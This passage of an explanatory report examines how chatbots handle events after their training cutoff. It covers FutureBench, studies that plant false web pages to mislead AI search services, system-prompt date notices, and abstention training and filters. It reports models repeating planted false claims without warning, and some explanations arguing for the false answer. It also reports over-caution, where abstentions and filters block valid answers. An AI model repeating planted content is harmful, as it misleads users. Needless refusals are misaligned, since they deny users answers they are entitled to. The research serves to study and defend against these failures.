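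Verify reduced Claude's adoption of false answers about later events by 10.7 points, but it also reduced Claude's accuracy with true passages by 15.6 points. Even if half of all passages were false, Verify would have removed more correct answers than it prevented false ones. Of the 247 replies in which Claude stopped adopting a false answer, 243 became abstentions and four became correct, while 290 of its correct answers from true passages also became abstentions. For every model in the table, the drop in accuracy with true passages was larger than any drop in false adoption on these later events.

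On events before the cutoff, the Verify prompt made GPT-5.1 abstain more often when the passage was true and adopt far more of the false answers when it was not. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% with Baseline to 62.5%, almost entirely because of abstentions. In 552 cases with a false passage, it answered correctly with Baseline but gave the planted answer with Verify. The Adversarial-Aware prompt restored the correct answer in 546 of them.

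That prompt lowered adoption in all five models tested on the older events and changed their accuracy with true passages by less than one point. It helped less on the later events, where the models had no knowledge of their own to rely on. o4-mini's adoption rate was still 75.2%, and its accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points, as much as with Verify.

A false passage can lead a model to report a future date as if it had already passed. In one case, o4-mini was asked when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10. Without a passage, it gave the correct date, 14 October 2025. With the Verify prompt and a false passage, it answered 10 October 2028, about two years after the study came out.

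Lai and Huang took 31 later questions on which o4-mini had given up a correct answer in this way, and asked it to state what it knew, compare that with the passage, and then reply. It adopted the false answer on 27 of them. None of its explanations mentioned the earlier answer or warned of a conflict, and some of the longer ones argued for the false claim.

FutureBench plants false details about real events. A report of an event that never happened might be easier to reject, for instance if the event is so large that it would have left other traces, but the study doesn't test this. Its passages also don't name a source, so a model can't treat a national newspaper differently from a joke site.

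### Data voids

On the live web, a service has to find a false page before its model can repeat the claim. This is most likely in a data void, a search topic with little or no reliable material. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small study of chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to four chatbots. Of the replies, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The researchers found little evidence that Russia had manipulated the chatbots by flooding the web, and they argue that references to these sites can result from gaps in credible information.

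For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created and filled data voids by inventing harmless false claims on 56 topics in business, health, law, politics and technology, and publishing one page about each. On a single day, they asked ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in an excited, a neutral and a skeptical tone, which produced 504 replies.

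Before the pages existed, the researchers asked ChatGPT 23 of the neutral questions. It denied the claim in 17 replies. In the other six, it related the claim to something real, and three of those replies also contained unsupported statements.

After publication, 156 of the 504 replies (31%) repeated content from the pages or listed them as sources. Of these, 144 repeated the content with a link to the page, five repeated it without a link, and seven only listed the page as a source. Guerra and colleagues found warnings or expressions of doubt in 40 (26.8%) of the 149 replies that repeated the content. The other 109, about 22% of all replies, passed on an invented claim with no warning.

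The 31% depends partly on the mix of pages. The researchers deliberately made some pages much harder to find than others, and the hardest never appeared in a reply. Excluding those pages, the rate was 42.3%.

Planted content appeared at similar rates across the three services, in 33% of Gemini's replies and 30% of those from each of the other two.

| Tone of the question | Replies containing planted content | Warnings, among replies that repeated it | All replies that repeated it without a warning |
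|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 57 of 168 (34%) | 14 of 55 (25%) | 41 of 168 (24%) |
| Neutral | 52 of 168 (31%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 42 of 168 (25%) |
| Skeptical | 47 of 168 (28%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 26 of 168 (15%) |

Neither tone nor choice of service had a statistically significant effect on whether planted content appeared. The results rule out any tone or service doubling or halving the odds compared with the average, but not smaller effects. Tone did affect whether replies included a warning. Guerra and colleagues conclude that skepticism helps only weakly, which is fair if the aim is to keep planted content out of replies. But a user who was misled only when planted content came without a warning would have been misled in 15% of cases after a skeptical question and 25% after a neutral one. The exact size of that difference is uncertain because the researchers didn't test it directly and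 the replies all concern the same 56 topics.

### Invented claims about breaking news

Guerra and colleagues used five kinds of data void: breaking news, newly coined terms, outdated terms, unfamiliar names for familiar ideas, and loaded questions based on conspiracy theories. Planted content appeared most often in replies about breaking news (44 of 90, or 49%), compared with 112 of 414 (27%) for the other four kinds combined.

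After accounting for differences such as how easy the pages were to find, the researchers estimated that the odds of success for breaking news were 3.57 times the average for the five kinds. If the average chance of success were 25% (odds of 1 to 3), the chance for breaking news would be about 54%. The estimate is imprecise because there were only ten breaking-news topics (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 8.2). Warnings were also more common for breaking news.

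All ten of these claims were attached to real events. For example, the 2026 Singapore Airshow took place, but the explanation of why small aircraft are always red was invented. The test question, written as if from a visitor, presupposed the claim by asking why so many small aircraft were red. Eight of the nine replies to it included planted content. All nine replies about the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi repeated a claim that green jackets there were coordinated political branding, but none of the replies about a food fair mentioned an invented spice.

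To avoid causing harm, the researchers rejected claims that a made-up incident or achievement had occurred at the event. The 49% therefore applies to false claims connected with real events, and may not hold for wholly invented events. The real event probably helped, since a search for the airshow returns recent pages and gives the false one a plausible setting. Guerra and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but didn't test it.

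Rumours already in circulation are different because fact-checkers may have answered them. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots, tested in January 2026 on ten claims then circulating about the news, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. That is far above the 5% in the study of Kremlin-linked sites, but the two tests used different claims and chatbots, so the figures don't show a trend.

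Chatbots may make such errors partly because they have become more willing to answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes an earlier NewsGuard audit. In 2024, most chatbots declined most questions about news and politics. A year later, with web search added, they answered all of NewsGuard's questions. The share of Gemini's replies containing false information rose from 7% to 17%, while Claude's share didn't change.

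A gap in reliable coverage of breaking news can also be filled. Since February 2026, the British fact-checker Full Fact has asked major chatbots about claims just before publishing articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing the new article, while others kept giving the wrong one.

### Fixed passages and live search

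FutureBench gives each model the same passage under every prompt, so a change in the answer must come from the change of prompt, apart from any drift in the model itself. It leaves out the search. Guerra and colleagues tested whole services, including the search, the choice of pages and the wording of the reply. For a user, the chance of reading an invented claim with no warning is

P(search finds the page) × P(model repeats it, if found) × P(no warning, if repeated).

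FutureBench measures only the middle term, and the passage is always the sole document. In the live experiment, the first two terms together come to 149/504, or about 30%, and the third is 109/149, or about 73%. Their product is the 22% given above. If a planted page is missing from a reply, the search may have missed it, or the model may have read and ignored it. The published rates don't separate these two cases.

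Salesforce research described in *Poisoning the Well* suggests that competing documents strongly affect how often false information reaches users. In controlled tests, about 80% of queries returned the attacker's answer, compared with nearly 25% when the collection held more than 100,000 clean documents. A high rate of accepting false claims from a single passage is therefore a poor estimate of how often a search service will mislead its users.

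*The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes a compromise between the two designs. A program searches a simulated internet and chooses which articles to open. In the adversarial version, the researchers place one false article at the top of the first results, then remove it before the next run. The article is certain to appear in the results, but the program can skip it or look for other evidence.

Live results also vary by topic and service. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports a seven-day test of ten fabricated topics, including a television show and a snack shop, on ten AI search services. Nine of the topics were each picked up by at least one service. The snack shop's planted posts were cited in 51.0% of 210 replies, while those for an invented storage box were never cited, apparently because the services misread its name. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A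 Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026), which seems to cover the same research, reports that four tools that search the English-language web cited one made-up concept, but that the other topics mostly failed. Counting every topic that succeeded on at least one service can therefore make an individual service look more vulnerable than it is.

Real events can also get little coverage, and a service may not use all of it. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compares four language models with three conventional search engines on 1,901 events from nine countries, all later than the models' cutoffs. The models drew on less local and less diverse news than the search engines did. Such a model might have fewer local articles to compare with a false report about a small event.

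Live tests are also hard to repeat, because search results and models change. Guerra and colleagues ran their questions daily before choosing the day to analyse. Between the last two runs, the outcome changed for 14–18% of topics, depending on the service.

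## Defences, and what each one costs

A chatbot's developer can use the system prompt, which the model receives with the user's question, to give today's date and explain what the model may have missed. The model may then search the web. Its training affects whether it answers or abstains, and some systems run a filter that can block the reply. None of these defences covers every kind of event, and each sometimes interferes with a good answer.

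### Date and cutoff notices

*System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German page in Anthropic's documentation, reproduces the Claude apps' system prompt of 1 September 2026 in English. The prompt lists the model's reliable knowledge as ending at the end of June 2026, and the app fills in the current date and time. Anthropic instructs Claude to answer "the way a highly informed individual in Jun 2026 would" when talking to someone from the current date. A person who had heard no news since June would expect to have missed things, whereas Gemini 3 insisted that 2025 had not arrived.

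Claude "often can't know either way and says so" when asked about events that may have happened after its training cutoff. It should neither confirm nor deny claims about that period if it can't check them. If someone asks who holds an office, it should give its latest information, warn that this may be out of date, and suggest a web search.

These instructions suit post-cutoff events well, but they suit future events less well if the model takes them literally. "Brazil won the 2038 final" is a claim about a time after June 2026, but Claude shouldn't stay neutral about it, because the date in the prompt shows that it is false. The model still has to compare that date with 2038. Llama 3.1 8B often failed to compare dates when playing dead characters, until its prompt included an instruction to do so.

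A cutoff notice doesn't help with questions about the invented Tromsø summit of 2017, because that date is years before any current model's cutoff. Two other instructions in the Fable 5.1 prompt do apply. Anthropic tells Claude to point out any name, figure or fact it can't verify, and to admit that it doesn't know "rather than guessing" if it has no real basis for one. Anthropic did not include these instructions in the 9 November 2026 prompts for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In those prompts, it asks Claude to admit when it isn't certain of something it recalls, which is weaker protection if the model gives an invented name a high probability.

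The prompts show how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, but not how often it does. In the clinical study, a one-line warning reduced elaboration on fabricated details but did not eliminate it, and a cutoff notice may also help only partly.

The notices also don't cover every case. Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains that the company uses them to supply the date in its website and mobile apps, but that updates to them don't apply to the API, through which other companies build on Claude. Those companies have to write their own. Users of the apps can also switch models partway through a conversation, so earlier messages may mention a different cutoff. Anthropic warns Claude that these messages may be accurate.

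Anthropic must also choose which cutoff to put in the prompt. For Opus 4.6 it uses the end of May 2025, although it lists the model's training data as running to August 2025. The earlier date makes Claude less likely to deny a real event from that summer, which the training data covers thinly. It could also lead Claude to withhold judgment on a June event it knows about.

Outsiders know less about other companies' notices. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026) that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts for its chat products. The forum threads about GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 give only a partial picture of OpenAI's notices.

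### Notices about single events

Anthropic has also written specific events into its prompts. *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) states that Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, took office on 20 January 2025 and is the current president. The election and inauguration came before the model's stated knowledge limit of May 2025, so a general notice about later events would not have covered them.

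According to Willison, without this line Opus 4.6 would have denied that Trump was president. He attributes this to the model's cutoff combined with training data showing that Trump had falsely claimed to win in 2020. A model trained on thousands of pages rejecting that claim could plausibly reject a later, true claim that Trump won.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) has no such line. Willison attributes the change to the newer model's later cutoff, January 2026, which is plausible because its training data would include many more pages that treat Trump as president. But he doesn't report testing either model with and without the line, so his explanation remains an informed guess.

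The line could eventually cause the error it now prevents. It calls Trump "the current president" without giving a date. Opus 4.6's prompt still contained it in November 2026, nine months after the model's release. Anyone still using the same prompt after the next president took office would be instructing the model to give the wrong name.

A notice for Claude Opus 5 avoids this problem. Anthropic released two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later it suspended access to both to comply with American export controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so it could easily have mistaken a question about the suspension for one about an invented event.

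Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives these dates and says that Claude knows about the events "only from this notice". If someone asks, Claude should confirm that the suspension happened, allow for later developments, and look for newer information when it can search. Willison (2026) quoted the notice on his blog in August and said it was meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls.

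This is a good way to handle one event, but the developer has to notice the problem and then write a paragraph about it. Nobody could do that for every election, storm and football match since May. A user could also forge a notice. Anthropic tells Claude to be careful with text in a user's message that claims to come from the company, particularly if it encourages behaviour that conflicts with Claude's values, which a false sports result doesn't obviously do.

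### When to search, and what an empty result means

Search can cover events that no notice mentions. In the Opus 4.6 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to use a tool that could supply missing information before asking the user to look it up. In the Opus 4.7 prompt, Anthropic tells it to check which tools it has before deciding that it can't do something. Anthropic gives the example "did my team win last night", where Claude may have to find out which team the user supports and then fetch the score.

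That question also assumes the team played last night. If it didn't, the most recent score will be from an earlier match, and a model that reports it without the date will give a wrong answer even though the search result was correct.

Willison points out that the published prompts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools, so they don't contain all the text Claude receives about when to search. When he asked Claude to list its tools in April 2026, the list included a web search tool and one for sports data. A sports database could be safer than a general search for some questions, since it would normally mark an unplayed match as scheduled.

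Whether a search is worthwhile depends on how the event's date compares with the model's cutoff and with today. The table shows this for three questions put to a model in November 2026, when its cutoff is May 2025.

| Question | Should it search? | Reply if it finds no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who won the 2038 World Cup final? | Not for a result, since today's date settles the matter | "That final hasn't been played yet." |
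| Who won the men's figure skating at the 2026 Winter Olympics? | Yes, because the Games took place after the cutoff | "The Games are over, but I couldn't find the result." |
| Who chaired the 2017 Tromsø Summit on Desert Farming? | Yes, because the model doesn't recognise the name | "I found no summit by that name. Could it have another title?" |

In the last case, it would be tempting to reply that there was no such summit. Whether the search justifies this depends on how often it finds real events of the same kind. Let p be the chance, before searching, that the event was real, and s the chance that the search finds a page about it if it was. If the search never returns a page about an invented event, then

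P(real | nothing found) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

Suppose half the obscure summits that people ask about are real, and the search finds a page for 70% of the real ones. After an empty search, there is still a 23% chance that the summit took place, so a model that flatly denied it would be wrong almost a quarter of the time. For a past World Cup final, s might be 99.9%, and the chance would be 0.1%. For a local election that ended an hour ago, s might be only 20%, which leaves a 44% chance. (All these numbers are invented.)

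A second search with a different spelling or language raises s for an event with a page somewhere online, but not for a meeting recorded only in a printed leaflet. A useful reply mentions what the model searched for, because the user may spot a wrong name or know of a better source.

The model also has to decide whether to answer from memory when a search fails. Under Anthropic's rule for children's medicines, if Claude can't search or can't find the product's label, it should give no dose from memory and should refer the parent to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. If asked who holds an office, it may give its old information with a warning. The difference is reasonable, since a former minister's name does less harm than a wrong dose. But neither rule helps when a user asks who chairs an invented summit, because the model has no old information to give.

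Search also exposes the model to planted pages, and prompting it to check what it reads can reduce the number of true answers it gives, as happened with several models in FutureBench. A model can search only if the service allows it, which in Claude's apps depends partly on a setting that users can turn off.

### Early training to abstain

Developers can also train a model to recognise questions that it shouldn't answer. Early versions of this training taught the model to use fixed phrases such as "I am unsure" or to state its confidence as a percentage. In 2024, Deng and colleagues tried to teach two small models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B, to explain why a question had no answer.

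The researchers wrote only 20 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions by hand, five for each of four categories, including "futuristic". Each model then used these examples to rewrite thousands of ordinary questions, including 824 for the futuristic category. To give an invented example, a model might turn "Who won the 2018 final?" into "Who will win the 2042 final?" Because the researchers knew which category they had asked for, they could tell the model why the new question had no answer and have it write a suitable reply.

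Some rewritten questions were bound to be faulty. Deng and colleagues had the model score how much each new question and reply differed from the original pair, rather than identify the questions that still had answers, which it might have been unable to do. They kept the pairs that scored above 80, trained the model on them, and stopped after three rounds. They report that both models became better at detecting unanswerable questions in every category.

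The method needed very little human writing, but a question can be very different from the original and still have an answer. A model trained in 2024 to treat 2026 as the future would also need today's date to override that habit.

### ParallelEvents and SYNAPSE

More recently, researchers have tried to teach models new events and abstention together. In September 2026, Zheng and colleagues released ParallelEvents, their collection of invented events for 2030 to 2035, along with a training method called SYNAPSE. They tested SYNAPSE on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

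First, GPT-4.1 writes news articles about the invented events, and the smaller model learns to predict the articles' text. The smaller model then trains on preference pairs, each with a question, a preferred reply and a rejected one. For an event in the articles, the preferred reply is the correct answer, and the rejected reply is a wrong answer or an abstention. In other pairs, the preferred reply is an abstention.

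| Question about | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| An invented event from 2030–2035 that isn't in the articles | There is no record of such an event, perhaps with a guess labelled as a guess | A confident description of the event |
| An invented event from 2036 or later | It falls after the knowledge cutoff of December 2035, so the model can't answer | A confident description of the event |
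| A tiny detail of an event in the articles, such as the temperature that day | What the model knows about the event, followed by an admission that it lacks the detail | An invented detail |

The distinction between the first two rows is sound, because a missing record is evidence only for years that the training data covers. The preferred reply for 2030–2035 is also limited to "no record" and doesn't claim that the event didn't happen.

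For the pairs that reward abstention, training tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × [log A − log H]).

A is the probability of the abstaining reply divided by its probability before this stage of training, and H is the same ratio for the hallucinated reply. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and Zheng and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start, A and H are both 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If abstaining becomes ten times as probable and the hallucination a tenth as probable, the bracket equals about 4.6 and the loss falls to about 0.49.

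A model could reduce this loss by abstaining on everything, but abstention is the rejected reply in the pairs about events in the articles. To do well on both sets of pairs, the model has to learn which events it knows.

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect with 258 unanswerable questions about unseen events and tiny details. The first three columns of numbers show how often each model abstained after learning 542 facts. The last column shows its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

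| Model | Abstained before training | After training on event data | With general preference data added | MMLU-Pro, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% | 44.5% → 43.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% | 40.9% → 37.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 72.5% | 74.8% | 38.9% → 36.5% |

The final Llama model abstained on six more questions than the original, and Gemma on 21 more, but OLMo abstained on 29 fewer. The method therefore let two models learn hundreds of new facts without abstaining less often. That is useful, but it isn't strong evidence that the training reduces hallucination, because the researchers counted abstentions, and a reply that isn't an abstention might be a hallucination or a correction in unexpected words.

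The scores also combine all three kinds of question. A model that gave its cutoff as the reason for knowing nothing about a 2032 storm would presumably still get credit for abstaining, so the test can't show whether the models learned the distinction in the training pairs. The pairs don't involve today's date either, so a model trained on them might reply that the 2038 final is after its cutoff, which is true but less helpful than saying that it hasn't happened yet.

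The invented world is also much simpler than the real one. The 542 facts come from 29 events, so the model has read either several articles about an event or none. Real training data also contains many small summits that appear on only one or two pages.

### What new knowledge does to caution

In a smaller experiment, Zheng and colleagues taught 150 facts to Llama 3.1 8B. When they trained it only to predict the news articles, it abstained on 1.43% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 82.86% for the original model. The percentages fit a test of 70 questions, so the trained model would have abstained on one. The training repeated the same articles ten times, which may have exaggerated the effect, but the result is a warning for developers who want to update a model by training it on recent news.

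When the researchers raised the share of abstention examples in the training data from 10% to 50%, abstention rose by nearly 53% and accuracy on the new events fell by 6.2%. They consider that loss of accuracy modest.

The order of training mattered as well. The researchers combined their pairs with Tülu 3, a general set of preference data, in several ways.

| How Llama 3.1 8B trained on the two sets | Correct answers about new events | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
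|---|---|---|
| Switching between them at every step | 89.5% | 2.9% |
| Event pairs first, then Tülu 3 | 85.6% | 70.0% |
| Tülu 3 first, then event pairs | 81.0% | 70.0% |
| Switching between them every 100 steps | 77.9% | 82.9% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 82.86% as the abstention rate for the second method.)

The model with the most correct answers hardly ever abstained. Zheng and colleagues suspect that switching at every step dilutes the abstention examples, but they didn't test this separately. A developer who looked only at accuracy, in the table's middle column, would choose the model most likely to describe an event absent from its training data.

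Updating a model this way is also slow. For 542 facts, writing the data took about 18 hours and training took another eight on two powerful processors. The training also affected older knowledge, lowering the probability the model gave to the correct answer for 69% of a sample of 151 real historical facts that the original model knew well. It would take a model only a few seconds to search for the result of a match that ended an hour ago, so retraining makes more sense for events that people will ask about for months.

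### Abstaining with the answer at hand

SYNAPSE was developed because models abstained too much. In tests of existing retrieval methods, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 72.53% of questions about the invented events and answered only 17.09% correctly. Zheng and colleagues describe this in one part of their paper as excessive abstention even when the relevant facts were present, but write in another part that the methods often failed to retrieve those facts.

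The second description makes the result look less like a failure of the model, because abstaining is right when the facts are missing. Another experiment in the paper supports this description. With 32 retrieved facts placed directly in the prompt, Llama correctly answered 95.5% of the questions that depended on a single fact, so it evidently answers questions about events in the 2030s when it has the information. The 72.53% is therefore an uncertain measure of over-caution, and some of it probably reflects poor retrieval.

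Models with facts in the prompt still abstained on 44.13% of questions about an event's consequences. An example would be a question about what happened to insurance premiums after a 2032 typhoon. The facts don't contain the answer, so the model has to infer a likely one. SYNAPSE did much better on these questions. But a model that states as fact that premiums rose, when no document mentions it, is doing something close to what the abstention pairs are supposed to prevent. "Premiums probably rose" would give the user the same inference without presenting it as a reported fact.

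### The price of a filter

The last defence is a filter that blocks a reply if the question or the model's internal signals look suspicious. It might use an uncertainty threshold or a trained network like the one built from the Commit-Abstain Circuit. Even a filter that is usually right can block more good answers than bad ones, because most questions are about events that happened.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 questions are about events that have not happened, and that the model would invent an answer to all 20. A filter catches 90% of these and wrongly blocks 5% of the other 980. It stops 18 invented answers and blocks 49 valid questions, so 49 of its 67 refusals (73%) are mistakes. In the next table, only the number of questions about events that have not happened changes. All the numbers are made up.

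| Non-events per 1,000 questions | Fabrications stopped | Valid questions refused | Refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 97% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 18% |

This filter would look excellent on a test set in which half the questions are about non-events. For ordinary users, its value depends on how much worse a fabrication is than a needless refusal. With 20 non-events, the filter prevents 18 fabrications but causes 49 needless refusals, so it does more good than harm only if a fabrication is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a needless refusal. That seems likely for an alert about a result people have bet on, but less obvious for a pub quiz.

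The filter also helps less than it appears to if the model already declines some of these questions without it. If the model would decline 15 of the 20, only five fabrications remain, and a filter that catches 90% of them stops 4.5. It still refuses 49 valid questions, so a fabrication would have to be about 11 times as bad as a refusal for the filter to be worthwhile. The filter might catch even fewer, since the questions the model fails to decline may also be the hardest for the filter to detect.

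Using the filter to trigger a search leaves fewer valid questions unanswered. Suppose the system can answer 40 of the 49 flagged valid questions after searching, leaving nine unanswered. Suppose also that planted pages mislead the model about three of the 18 non-events, so the system stops 15 fabrications. The break-even point drops from 2.7 to 0.6 (9/15), and the service pays for 67 extra searches. The gain would disappear if planted pages were common for the events in question, or if the model treated every empty search as proof that nothing had happened.

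The same arithmetic applies to a choice between two models. Of the Llama models that Zheng and colleagues trained, the least cautious answered 89.5% of questions about the new events correctly and abstained on 2.9% of the unanswerable ones. The most cautious answered 77.9% correctly and abstained on 82.9%. If correct answers and correct abstentions count equally, the most cautious model does better when more than about 13% of questions are unanswerable. If a fabrication does more harm than a needless refusal, that threshold is lower.
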